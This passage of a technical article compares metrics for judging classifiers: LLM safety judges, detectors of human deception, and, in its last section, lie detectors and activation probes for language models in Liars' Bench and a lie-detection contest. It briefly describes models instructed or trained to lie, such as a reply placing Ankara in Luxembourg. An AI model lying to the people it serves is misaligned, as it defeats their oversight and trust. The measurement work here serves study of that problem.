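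With classes like these, evaluators must still decide what counts as correct, but readers can see the decision. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, 50 are fully correct, 15 are correct with a false addition, 10 are partial and 25 are wrong. The model scores 50% if only fully correct replies earn credit, 60% if partial replies do too, 65% if replies with a false addition do instead, and 75% if all three classes do. Readers who have all four counts can calculate whichever score suits their purpose.

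## Choosing a judge by accuracy or by balanced accuracy

An evaluator who wants to use a judge first has to choose one, usually by running several candidates on replies that people have already labelled. The choice can depend on the metric. Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that evaluators who want to compare models should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of its recalls on the two classes. Their argument has five steps:

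1. The judge's purpose is to compare how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule.
2. The judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on every model.
3. The judge's measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR.
4. TPR − FPR is Youden's J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference.
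5. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it puts judges in the same order as J.

A judge with a J of 0.6 turns a true difference of 10 percentage points into a measured difference of 6, and one with a J of 0.3 turns it into 3. The algebra is correct, but the argument depends on constant error rates, and error rates often vary. A larger measured difference also doesn't necessarily make a better comparison, because sampling noise matters too.

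Collot and colleagues also object to accuracy because it depends on the mix of classes in the labelled replies. That mix is usually unbalanced, since violations are rare and expensive to collect. Recall on each class doesn't depend on the mix, as long as the items within each class stay equally hard. This argument applies only to judges that label one reply at a time. When a judge picks the better of two replies, the labels are naturally balanced, and the researchers consider accuracy suitable.

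### Two judges, 1,000 replies

The first example in the paper compares two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 83 (8.3%) were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed (FN) | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless replies flagged (FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Harmless replies passed (TN) | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 847/1000 = 0.85 | 895/1000 = 0.90 |
| TPR | 63/83 = 0.76 | 47/83 = 0.57 |
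| FPR | 133/917 = 0.15 | 69/917 = 0.08 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has higher accuracy than judge A but lower balanced accuracy. B also scores higher on F1, defined as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) (0.47 vs. 0.45), and on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes (0.71 vs. 0.68).

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that never flagged anything would score 0.917, higher than both candidates. The candidates' ranking by accuracy also depends on the class mix. If violations made up more than about 27% of the replies and each judge kept the same recall on each class, A would have the higher accuracy.

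But A is much worse if the evaluator wants to know how often the model breaks the rules. It flags 196 of the 1,000 replies, so its estimate of the rate is 19.6%, while B's is 11.6%. The true rate is 8.3%. B comes closer because its 36 missed violations offset about half of its 69 false positives. This too depends on prevalence. With the same error rates, A's estimate would be closer for any model that broke the rules more than about 25% of the time.

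### A larger difference with more noise

If error rates were constant and the test had unlimited replies, every judge with a positive J would rank the models correctly. A higher J helps only because real tests have a limited number of replies, so an evaluator has to compare the measured difference between models with the noise in it.

A yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of √(y(1 − y)), where y is the share of replies that the judge flags. This is 0.397 for judge A and 0.320 for judge B. A's labels are noisier because it flags more replies. Dividing J by the standard deviation shows how well each judge separates two models with slightly different true rates. Collot and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they report the counts needed for it.

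| True rate of violations | Judge A, J / standard deviation | Judge B, J / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| 8.3% | 0.614/0.397 = 1.55 | 0.491/0.320 = 1.53 |
| 30% | 1.31 | 1.18 |

Near the prevalence in the example, the two judges separate models about equally well. Suppose two models differ by 4 points and the evaluator has 1,000 replies from each. Judge A would show a difference of about 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, and judge B a difference of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.4. The ratio of difference to standard error is about 1.4 for both, so neither result would be significant.

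Judge B is slightly better when violations are very rare, and judge A is better when they are common. The number of replies needed for a given level of certainty is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. At a true rate of 1%, A would need about 11% more replies than B, while at 30%, B would need about 23% more than A. These figures are for independent replies. If both models answer the same prompts, the noise may be smaller, and the reduction could differ between judges.

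The paper's second example is less favourable to balanced accuracy. Of 1,000 replies, 200 are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless replies, while judge B catches 40 and wrongly flags none. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60, and the researchers call it the better judge. But J divided by the standard deviation is 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so A would need about 34% more replies than B to detect the same small difference between models.

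The gap in J between these two judges is 0.025, well within the error expected from so few violations. A's uncorrected rate of 7% is slightly closer than B's 4% to the true rate of 20%, but both are far too low.

### What the simulation shows

Collot and colleagues also simulated choosing a judge 100,000 times. Each run had three candidate judges and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They scored the judges on a set of labelled replies and recorded which judge scored highest on each metric. They then checked which judge put the most pairs of models in the right order.

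| Metric used to choose | How often it chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Five models make ten pairs, so a loss of 0.033 is about a third of one pair. The loss from choosing by accuracy is twice as large. In further runs, the loss from using accuracy more than doubled when violations became very rare in the labelled set, while the loss from balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Labelling more replies helped every metric, but the gains were small beyond 1,000 to 2,000 replies.

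The simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of such judges are worse than chance, and seven in eight runs include at least one. An evaluator would normally discard such a judge or reverse its labels. Only about 7% of the simulated judges have a J as high as judge A's in the first example.

Some metrics are much better than others at ruling out these unrealistic candidates. Suppose 20% of the labelled replies are violations. A judge that flags 90% of violations and 95% of harmless replies is worse than chance, with a J of −0.05, but has an F1 of 0.32. A judge that flags 20% of violations and 5% of harmless replies has a J of 0.15 but an F1 of only 0.29, so choosing by F1 would favour the first judge. Some of balanced accuracy's lead therefore probably comes from avoiding judges that few people would consider. The researchers varied the class mix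 and sample sizes but report no run limited to judges better than chance, so the size of the lead among plausible candidates is unknown.

The sample sizes are also unclear. The main text gives 200 replies per model and 800 labelled replies for evaluating the judges, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The order of the other metrics also varies. When the researchers changed the number of replies per model, balanced accuracy typically led F1 by 2 to 5 points and accuracy by more than 10, so F1 ranked above accuracy instead of below it.

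### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its reported rate y with the formula for marking errors, x = (y − FPR) / J, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction. For judge A in the first example, this gives (0.196 − 0.145)/0.614 = 0.083, and judge B also gives 0.083. Both must match the true rate because the error rates come from the same replies. The correction becomes useful when the judge scores a new model. If judge A flagged 25% of that model's replies, the estimated true rate would be (0.25 − 0.145)/0.614, or about 17%.

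Correcting for the judges' error rates removes B's advantage in estimating absolute rates. With 1,000 new replies and a true rate of 8.3%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points for A and 2.1 for B if the error rates are known exactly. If the evaluator estimates the error rates from another 1,000 labelled replies like the ones in the example, both standard errors rise to about 2.8 points. A 95% interval then runs from about 3% to 14%, which is wide for a study with 1,000 hand-labelled replies.

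The formula fails when J is zero, because such a judge gives no information about the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* requires only that J is not zero and that the labelled replies are independent of the test replies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires J to be positive. The human labels must also be right, and the judge must have the same error rates on the test replies as on the labelled ones.

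*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction after GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84. The paper acknowledges that the correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

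Even with such a good judge, a correction can be uncertain when the behaviour is rare. The estimated FPR of 3.2% is based on three errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. If the judge called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%, but FPRs within that interval would give corrected rates from zero to about 4.5%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates when it calculates its confidence intervals.

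When two models share the same error rates, the FPR cancels out of their comparison, and the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by J. Dividing by J restores the size of the difference but increases the noise by the same factor, so the evidence that one model is better gets no stronger. Fiedler shows that the part of the variance due to test replies grows as 1/J². At a J of 0.2, that part is 25 times as large as in the uncorrected difference.

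### When the judge treats models differently

Everything so far assumes that a judge makes the same errors on every model. Collot and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that some judges favour replies from related models. Fiedler found the biology case in which judges reversed the order of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He also compared these models on three other subjects. His results can be used to check whether the judge with the higher balanced accuracy gave the better comparison. The table averages each judge's balanced accuracy over the two models.

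| Subject | Gemma 3's true lead | Mistral Large: balanced accuracy | Mistral Large: measured lead | Gemma 4 31B: balanced accuracy | Gemma 4 31B: measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.003 | 0.73 | −0.046 | 0.83 | −0.038 |
| Biology | +0.048 | 0.62 | −0.127 | 0.68 | −0.115 |
| Law | +0.026 | 0.58 | +0.025 | 0.72 | −0.040 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | 0.70 | +0.093 | 0.70 | +0.012 |

In maths and biology, the judge with the higher balanced accuracy was slightly closer to the truth. In law, the judge with the higher balanced accuracy was much further from the truth than the other and put the wrong model ahead, although its interval included zero. In engineering, the judges had almost the same balanced accuracy but very different errors. Fiedler points out that the near-perfect results in law and engineering were lucky, because the judges that produced them each misjudged both models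 by similar amounts. If Mistral Large's error rates in law had been constant, its J of about 0.16 would have shrunk the lead from 0.026 to about 0.004.

Four subjects and two judges are too few to show how often the rule fails. But the errors came mostly from the judges treating the two models differently, which overall balanced accuracy does not measure.

In maths, as in biology, correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the comparison worse. Mistral Large accepted 94.7% of Qwen's correct answers and 88.7% of Gemma's. It rejected 56.9% of Qwen's wrong answers and 50.9% of Gemma's. Fiedler's correction changed the measured gap from −0.046 to −0.089, and the corrected interval excluded the true value of +0.003.

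Using another model's rates shifts the corrected estimate by

[x·ΔTPR − (1 − x)·ΔTNR] / J

where x is the true accuracy of the model being corrected, the differences are its rates minus the other model's, and J is the other model's. For Gemma, the formula gives a shift of about −0.05, most of the error in its corrected accuracy. The interval for the difference in J between the two models ran from −0.253 to +0.016. Since it includes zero, a significance test would not have ruled out using the same rates for both.

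Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, with intervals, and treating a reassuring result as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. The evaluator needs labelled replies from every model to check whether sharing is safe, so sharing saves less labelling.

### Similar balanced accuracy, opposite errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found the same problem in a much larger set of tests. They re-evaluated five judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. They split one dataset into its four parts, making 14 test sets in total. LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard ranks judges by average balanced accuracy.

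On one set, summaries of media interviews, two judges had almost identical balanced accuracy but made opposite errors.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Supported claims wrongly rejected | 3.7% | 25.1% |
| Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Lowest share of unsupported claims reported for any system | 6.3% | 29.7% |

Human annotators labeled 18.6% of the best system's claims as unsupported. A researcher using GPT-4 Turbo would conclude that the task was nearly solved, while one using MiniCheck-RoBERTa would see a serious problem. The judges' balanced accuracies do not show this difference. They would have been enough to compare systems if each judge's error rates had been constant.

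The judge Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had different error rates for different models on a set of answers to web-search questions. People found that 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's were unsupported, but the judge reported 4.3% and 26.2%, which widened the gap from 3 points to almost 22. Constant error rates would have multiplied the true gap by J, which can't be greater than 1, so the gap could not have grown except through sampling noise. The counts imply that the judge wrongly rejected at least 23% of Llama's supported claims and at most about 4% of GPT-4's. The judge also reported a higher rate of unsupported claims for Llama than for Mistral 7B (23.9%), although people had found that Mistral's rate, 8.4%, was more than twice Llama's.

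Godbole and Jia report how well each judge ranked six systems on each of six datasets. For each judge, the next table shows the average Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human ranking, along with its average balanced accuracy on the same datasets. The table includes AlignScore, an older automatic measure.

| Judge | Average balanced accuracy | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 0.84 |
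| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 76.6% | 0.67 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.8% | 0.69 |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 72.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.9% | 0.80 |
| AlignScore | 71.6% | 0.71 |

GPT-4 Turbo has the highest balanced accuracy and produces the best rankings, but there is little relation between the two measures among the other judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has the second-lowest balanced accuracy but produces the second-best rankings.

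These rankings are weak evidence because swapping one pair of neighbouring systems changes tau by 0.13, and many of the systems had similar true error rates. Godbole and Jia consider the correlations unreliable and prefer to count how often a judge finds a significant difference where the human labels show none, or misses one that they do show. By this measure, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did better than GPT-4 Turbo, getting 20% of pairs wrong compared with 26%. Their tables contain only one case in which a judge found a significant difference in the opposite direction to a significant human result. The judges therefore seem more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

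The same paper tested ways to make the absolute rates from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B more accurate. The researchers adjusted the judge using labelled claims from one system, measured the average error in its reported rates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn.

| Dataset | No adjustment | Rogan-Gladen correction | Threshold chosen for the most accurate rate | Threshold chosen for the highest balanced accuracy |
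|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 3.9 points | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Web-search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Setting the threshold to maximize balanced accuracy made the reported rates worse on all four datasets. This is strong evidence against using balanced accuracy to tune a judge whose raw rates people will take as the true rates. It doesn't contradict Collot and colleagues, who recommend that threshold for comparing models.

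The Rogan-Gladen correction helped on only one dataset, and it failed worst when the labelled system made few errors. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's claims were unsupported, too few to estimate the judge's recall on such claims. Basing the correction on GPT-3.5's labelled claims raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Basing it on those of Llama 2 13B, 9.6% of which were unsupported, lowered the average error from 3.5 to 1.8 points. The labelled replies used for a correction should therefore include many examples of both classes.

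### Matching the metric to the decision

For comparing models, balanced accuracy is a better first filter for judges than accuracy, because a judge can get high accuracy by favouring the common class. Among the remaining judges, J divided by the standard deviation at the expected prevalence is a better guide to how many replies the comparison will need. Neither figure is enough without the judge's error rates on each model, particularly if the models write in different styles or one is related to the judge.

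To estimate an absolute rate, an evaluator should compare the judge's reported rate with the true rate on labelled replies. The two rates can be close because the judge's false positives and missed cases cancel. These errors may not cancel at a different prevalence, so the labelled replies need about the same prevalence as the test. Otherwise the reported rate needs a correction, preferably using labelled replies from the model under test.

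If the evaluator has those labels, Fiedler's results favour PPI++, the estimator that ranked the two models correctly in biology. PPI++ starts from the rate in the human labels and adds λ times the difference between the judge's rate on the test replies and its rate on the labelled ones. It sets λ to reduce the variance, and λ approaches zero as J does. In Fiedler's tests, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference in maths, law and engineering, but most of its biology intervals did not.

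When a judge's labels lead directly to action, such as blocking a reply, the costs of the two errors should decide. If a missed violation costs c₁ and a false alarm costs c₂, and π is the share of violations, the expected cost per reply is

c₁·π·(1 − TPR) + c₂·(1 − π)·FPR

Accuracy gives a missed violation and a false alarm equal weight. Balanced accuracy gives a missed violation (1 − π)/π times the weight of a false alarm, which is about 11 times at a prevalence of 8.3%. In the first example, judge A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better judge if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. A safety team that sends flagged replies to a quick human check might well accept the extra false alarms, but a service that automatically suspends users probably would not.

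## Unequal classes in tests of human deception

The choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy also matters in an older line of research on programs that label a person's statement truthful or deceptive from its wording. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of this work in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They searched seven databases, using software to rank abstracts by likely relevance, and kept 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers. They left out fake news and lies told by language models.

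Pooling the results required each classifier's accuracy, so the pooled analysis excludes 1,491 classifiers that lacked it. It also excludes 123 that made unusual comparisons, such as one kind of lie against another, and 328 with too little information about the method. That should leave 4,194, but the analysis has 3,653, from 161 reports and 97 datasets. The listed exclusions don't account for the other 541.

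Loconte and colleagues also adjusted for the class mix. They converted each accuracy A into log odds, ln(A / (1 − A)), and fitted a line against m, the share of items in the larger class:

log odds = 1.07 + 1.40 × (m − 0.5)

The model also allows for differences between datasets and between reports. With equal classes (m = 0.5), the line gives an accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

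That interval describes the average, and individual results vary far more. If the differences between datasets and reports follow a normal curve, as the model assumes, the published variances imply that 95% of new studies with equal classes would have a true accuracy between 33% and 95%. The labels are also uncertain, and changing the metric would not correct any that are wrong. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check.

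### One accuracy, many possible detectors

The 74.4% for equal classes is also a balanced accuracy. With unequal classes, the same accuracy could correspond to a range of balanced accuracies. The next table lists each accuracy the meta-analysis predicts, along with its range of possible balanced accuracies.

| Share of larger class (majority baseline) | Predicted accuracy | Lowest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
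|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 77.0% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.91 |

At a 90/10 split, a detector could reach 83.6% by recognising none of the rare class and 92.9% of the common class, for a balanced accuracy of 0.46. It could also recognise all of the rare class and 81.8% of the common class, for 0.91. In general, when A is no higher than m (and at least 1 − m), the limits are

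lowest = A / (2m), highest = 1 − (1 − A) / (2m)

When accuracy A is higher than the majority baseline m, balanced accuracy is at least 0.5 + (A − m) / (2(1 − m)). An accuracy above the baseline therefore guarantees a balanced accuracy above 0.5, but an accuracy below the baseline doesn't show that a detector is useless.

The fitted line drops below the majority baseline once the larger class exceeds about 82% of the items. Loconte and colleagues conclude that classifiers make too little use of the imbalance. That is true if the aim is accuracy, since always giving the common answer would score 90% at a 90/10 split. But the classifiers may tell lies from truths just as well on unbalanced data as on balanced data. At a 90/10 split, a classifier that recognised 86% of the common class and 63% of the rare class would have an accuracy of 83.6% and a balanced accuracy of 0.74, the same as the pooled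 figure for equal classes.

Published results sometimes contain enough information to settle the question. About a third of the classifiers in the review came with both accuracy and F1. If the F1 is for the rare class, and π is that class's share of the items, then

recall on the rare class = F1 × (1 − A) / (2π × (1 − F1))

This works because false positives and false negatives together make up a fraction 1 − A of the items, where A is accuracy. With an accuracy of 83.6% and a 90/10 split, an F1 of 0.5 implies a balanced accuracy of 0.83, while an F1 of 0.1 implies 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

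### Moving a detector to a different class mix

If a study reports a detector's recall on each class, readers can calculate what its accuracy would be with a different split between the classes. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reports these recalls for several kinds of detector on seven collections of texts. One existing collection consists mainly of short essays in which people argued for or against their real opinion on disputed topics such as abortion. Half of the essays are deceptive.

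OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, given a simple prompt and no examples, recognised 7% of the deceptive essays and 99% of the truthful ones, for an accuracy of 0.53. Logistic regression, a basic statistical model that uses features such as word counts and pronouns, did clearly better. The last column below is calculated by applying the measured recalls to a test in which 82% of the texts are truthful.

| Detector | Deceptive texts recognised | Truthful texts recognised | Accuracy at 50/50 | Accuracy at 82/18 (calculated) |
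|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 64% | 0.65 | 0.64 |

If 18% of the texts were deceptive, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy would be 0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 0.82. The change in class mix raises its accuracy from just above chance to well above that of logistic regression, although the model still misses 93% of the lies. GPT-4o-mini would have the higher accuracy whenever fewer than about 37% of the texts were deceptive. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 for logistic regression, whatever the mix. These figures assume that each model's recalls would stay the same, which they might not if the new texts were of a different kind.

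In one of the same study's own collections, deceptive texts are the larger class. Velutharambath and colleagues asked people in Germany to argue for a claim and counted a text as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim. In the part used for training, 64% of the texts were deceptive. A small German language model trained on these labels had an accuracy of 0.64, the same as always answering "deceptive". It recognised 95% of the deceptive texts and 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4o-mini recognised 27% of the deceptive texts and 89% of the truthful ones. Its accuracy was lower, at 0.50, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.58 against the German model's 0.52.

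F1 doesn't settle this comparison, because the ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Velutharambath and colleagues describe their overall F1 scores as macro averages, but the printed values for this collection match averages weighted by class size. The German model leads on the weighted averages, 0.54 to 0.46, while GPT-4o-mini would lead on macro averages, 0.48 to 0.45.

GPT-4o-mini's tendency to answer "truthful" is common among the language models tested, but it depends on the prompt. Smaller models labelled more texts deceptive when prompted to reason step by step. This shift raises accuracy where deceptive texts are common and lowers it where they are rare, even if the model gets no better at telling them from truthful ones.

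### A game in which 18% of messages are lies

*Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested whether deception detectors do better when they can read the conversation before a message. It used 20 recorded games of Avalon, in which players try to work out who is secretly on the evil side. Evil players lie to stay hidden, and so does Merlin, a good character who knows who the evil players are. Of the 2,384 messages, 82% are truthful and 18% deceptive.

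One of the four detectors, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the messages by following instructions in a prompt. The other three were two small language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that uses counts of features in the text. Clay and colleagues trained these three on a similar game, Mafia, and labelled everything a mafia member said as deceptive. Each detector judged every message twice, once on its own and once with all the earlier messages in the game.

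Besides accuracy and balanced accuracy, they report macro precision. The precision of a class is the share of items labeled as that class that belong to it, and macro precision is the average over the two classes. Each cell in the table shows the result without the game history first, then the result with it.

| Detector | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.378 → 0.695 | 0.520 → 0.525 | 0.514 → 0.521 |
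| ModernBERT | 0.820 → 0.727 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0.410 → 0.482 |
| RoBERTa | 0.820 → 0.820 | 0.486 → 0.500 | 0.410 → 0.410 |
| SVM | 0.820 → 0.815 | 0.500 → 0.467 | 0.410 → 0.410 |

Two of the balanced accuracies can't be right. At an 82/18 split, an accuracy of 0.820 requires a balanced accuracy of at least 0.50, and 0.815 requires at least 0.497. ModernBERT's accuracy and macro precision with history imply a balanced accuracy of 0.486, the value listed for RoBERTa, so that value probably belongs one row up. The SVM's 0.467 is probably a misprint for 0.497, which the paper gives elsewhere for an SVM with the same two other scores. Neither error affects the overall result, because all these values are close to chance.

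The paper's main claim is that history helps Gemini, raising its accuracy by "up to 31%". Accuracy rises by about 32 percentage points, but the other two metrics barely change. Balanced accuracy rises by 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.016 if the messages are independent, and macro precision rises by 0.007.

Together, accuracy and balanced accuracy show how Gemini's recall changed for each class. With history, the share of lies it recognised fell from about 74% to about 26%, while the share of truthful messages it recognised rose from about 30% to about 79%. The macro precisions calculated from these recalls match the published ones. Gemini went from calling 71% of the messages deceptive to calling 22% deceptive, which raises accuracy on a test with few lies. Clay and colleagues note that accuracy can mislead on unbalanced data and that Gemini became worse at recognising lies, but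 still conclude that history improves its performance.

They also conclude that history makes the older methods worse. For ModernBERT, only accuracy clearly supports this, falling by 9 points, while macro precision rises. Without history, ModernBERT never labelled a message deceptive, so its precision on lies counted as zero and its macro precision was half of its 0.82 precision on truthful messages. With history, it labelled some messages deceptive, mostly wrongly, but the correct labels were enough to raise its macro precision. Its balanced accuracy was at or slightly below chance.

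Clay and colleagues retrained ModernBERT with the layout of Gemini's prompt. When given no history, the retrained model labelled every message deceptive. Its accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.180, but its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50.

Which detector is best also depends on the metric. Detectors that never flag a lie score highest on accuracy. Gemini scores highest on the other two metrics, but its balanced accuracy of 0.525 is only about two standard errors above chance. Even that small margin may be inflated, because the printed prompt includes a sample lie that Gemini had composed from the deceptive messages in the test set.

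Macro precision is a poor substitute for balanced accuracy here. A detector that correctly flagged one message as a lie and flagged nothing else in the test would have perfect precision on lies and a macro precision of 0.91, but a balanced accuracy of 0.501.

A smaller test in the same paper is easier to interpret because its classes are equal. Clay and colleagues tried five prompts on 480 messages, half of them deceptive, and accuracy ranged from 0.506 to 0.548. The prompt that combined two others scored 0.510, and they say the main test's prompt was also a combination of two. The main test's accuracy of 0.695, read alone, could make Gemini seem fairly good at this task.

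### When plain accuracy is the right metric

Accuracy is still the better measure when the test has the same class mix as the setting of use and a missed lie is as bad as a false accusation. The user then cares about the share of decisions that will be wrong, which accuracy measures directly. Balanced accuracy would give too much weight to the rare class.

The game data meet the first condition for anyone who wants to judge messages from similar games. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy among those tested is to believe every message, which is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 30.5% for Gemini with history. A user can therefore correctly reject Gemini on accuracy, provided that they compare its score with the majority baseline. Likewise, someone facing a 90/10 split with equally bad errors would do better to ignore a detector that scores 83.6%, the figure in the meta-analysis,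 and always give the more common answer.

The mix of truthful and deceptive statements in a test often differs from the mix in real use because researchers choose it. In two of the collections that Velutharambath and colleagues built, each participant wrote one truthful and one deceptive text, so the even split does not measure how often people lie. Accuracy on these texts would apply directly to real use only if half of the statements there were lies.

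Treating a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad is also odd for a lie detector, because when lies are rare it usually favours having no detector at all. For every 100 messages in the game, believing everything misses 18 lies, while Gemini with history misses about 13 and makes about 17 false accusations. Gemini is therefore worth using only if a missed lie is at least 3.7 times as bad as a false accusation. If a missed lie is more than about 4.9 times as bad, distrusting every message is better still. Balanced accuracy implies a ratio of about 4.6 at this split, which happens to fall inside that narrow range. A user whose ratio lies outside it would do better with no detector, even though Gemini's balanced accuracy is above 0.5.

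## Lie detectors for language models under three metrics

To decide whether a language model has lied, a researcher needs to know what the model believes as well as what it wrote. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has lied if it knows that the capital is Canberra, but has made a mistake if it learned the wrong fact.

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, offers one way to label lies. As EleutherAI describes the method, researchers ask a model the same question several times without pressure to lie. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A later reply that contradicts this belief, for example after an instruction to deceive, counts as a lie.

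The rule doesn't depend on intent, which makes it practical but leads to some odd labels. In one reply that counts as a lie, the model correctly says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. EleutherAI notes that this isn't a lie in the ordinary sense. A detector that looked for attempts to mislead would not flag the reply, and would be marked wrong for that.

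Some detectors are judges that read only the conversation. Others are probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. Most detectors of either kind give each reply a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict of "lie" or "honest". Of the three metrics, only AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

### A contest that changed its metric

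In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran a month-long contest called Aletheia's Quest, in which 19 teams built lie detectors. For each reply, a detector had to return a score and a verdict. The organisers ranked the entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. Teams could test their detectors on two datasets, Iris and Notus, which contained replies from Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super models. Some of these models had extra training that changed how they lied.

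EleutherAI competed and later published results for six baseline detectors. The best was a judge with a mean AUROC of 0.961 on Iris. EleutherAI says this judge had plausibly solved Iris before the contest began, and doubts that results on the dataset mean much. But the judge's balanced accuracy on Iris was only 0.821, so with both classes weighted equally, it got about 18% of its verdicts wrong.

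The AUROC puts a lower limit on how well a detector could do with a better threshold. Suppose that no threshold gives a Youden's J above j. The ROC curve then never rises above the line TPR = FPR + j, so the area above the curve is at least (1 − j)²/2. Since that area is 1 − AUROC, some threshold must give

balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2)

The last column of the table applies this formula to some of the baselines on Iris.

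| Detector and model family | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Nemotron | 0.970 | 0.833 | at least 0.88 |
| Judge, Qwen | 0.964 | 0.828 | at least 0.87 |
| Judge, Gemma | 0.949 | 0.802 | at least 0.84 |
| Follow-up probe, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.818 | at least 0.93 |
| Mean probe, Qwen | 0.950 | 0.635 | at least 0.84 |
| DYL probe, Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | at least 0.73 |

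Every threshold in the table performed worse than the best available one. The most extreme case is the DYL probe (named after the question "did you lie?"), which classified Qwen's replies no better than chance, even though a random lie had an 85% chance of scoring above a random honest reply.

Notus was difficult for a different reason. The judge's scores barely separated lies from honest replies (its AUROC averaged 0.556 and its balanced accuracy 0.541), so a new threshold would probably have helped little. EleutherAI's own judge-based detector raised the AUROC on Notus to 0.885.

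Balanced accuracy can also hide a detector that works backwards. On Gemma's replies in Iris, the DYL probe had an AUROC of 0.338, so it usually scored honest replies above lies. Its balanced accuracy was again 0.500, the score a detector gets by giving every reply the same verdict. EleutherAI later tested five probes of its own on a wider range of datasets and found that each probe reversed on at least one dataset. Flipping the scores would fix this, but only someone with labelled replies would know to do it.

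### How good scores lead to bad verdicts

A threshold is usually chosen using one set of replies and then applied to another. Suppose that the scores of honest replies and lies are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that lies score 1.49 standard deviations higher on average. The AUROC is then 0.854, the same as for the DYL probe on Qwen. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to these invented scores.

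| Threshold | Honest replies flagged | Lies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 23% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Set to flag 1% of honest replies | 1% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Set to flag 1% of honest replies in other data, where scores run 1.5 standard deviations higher | 0.01% | 1% | 0.50 |

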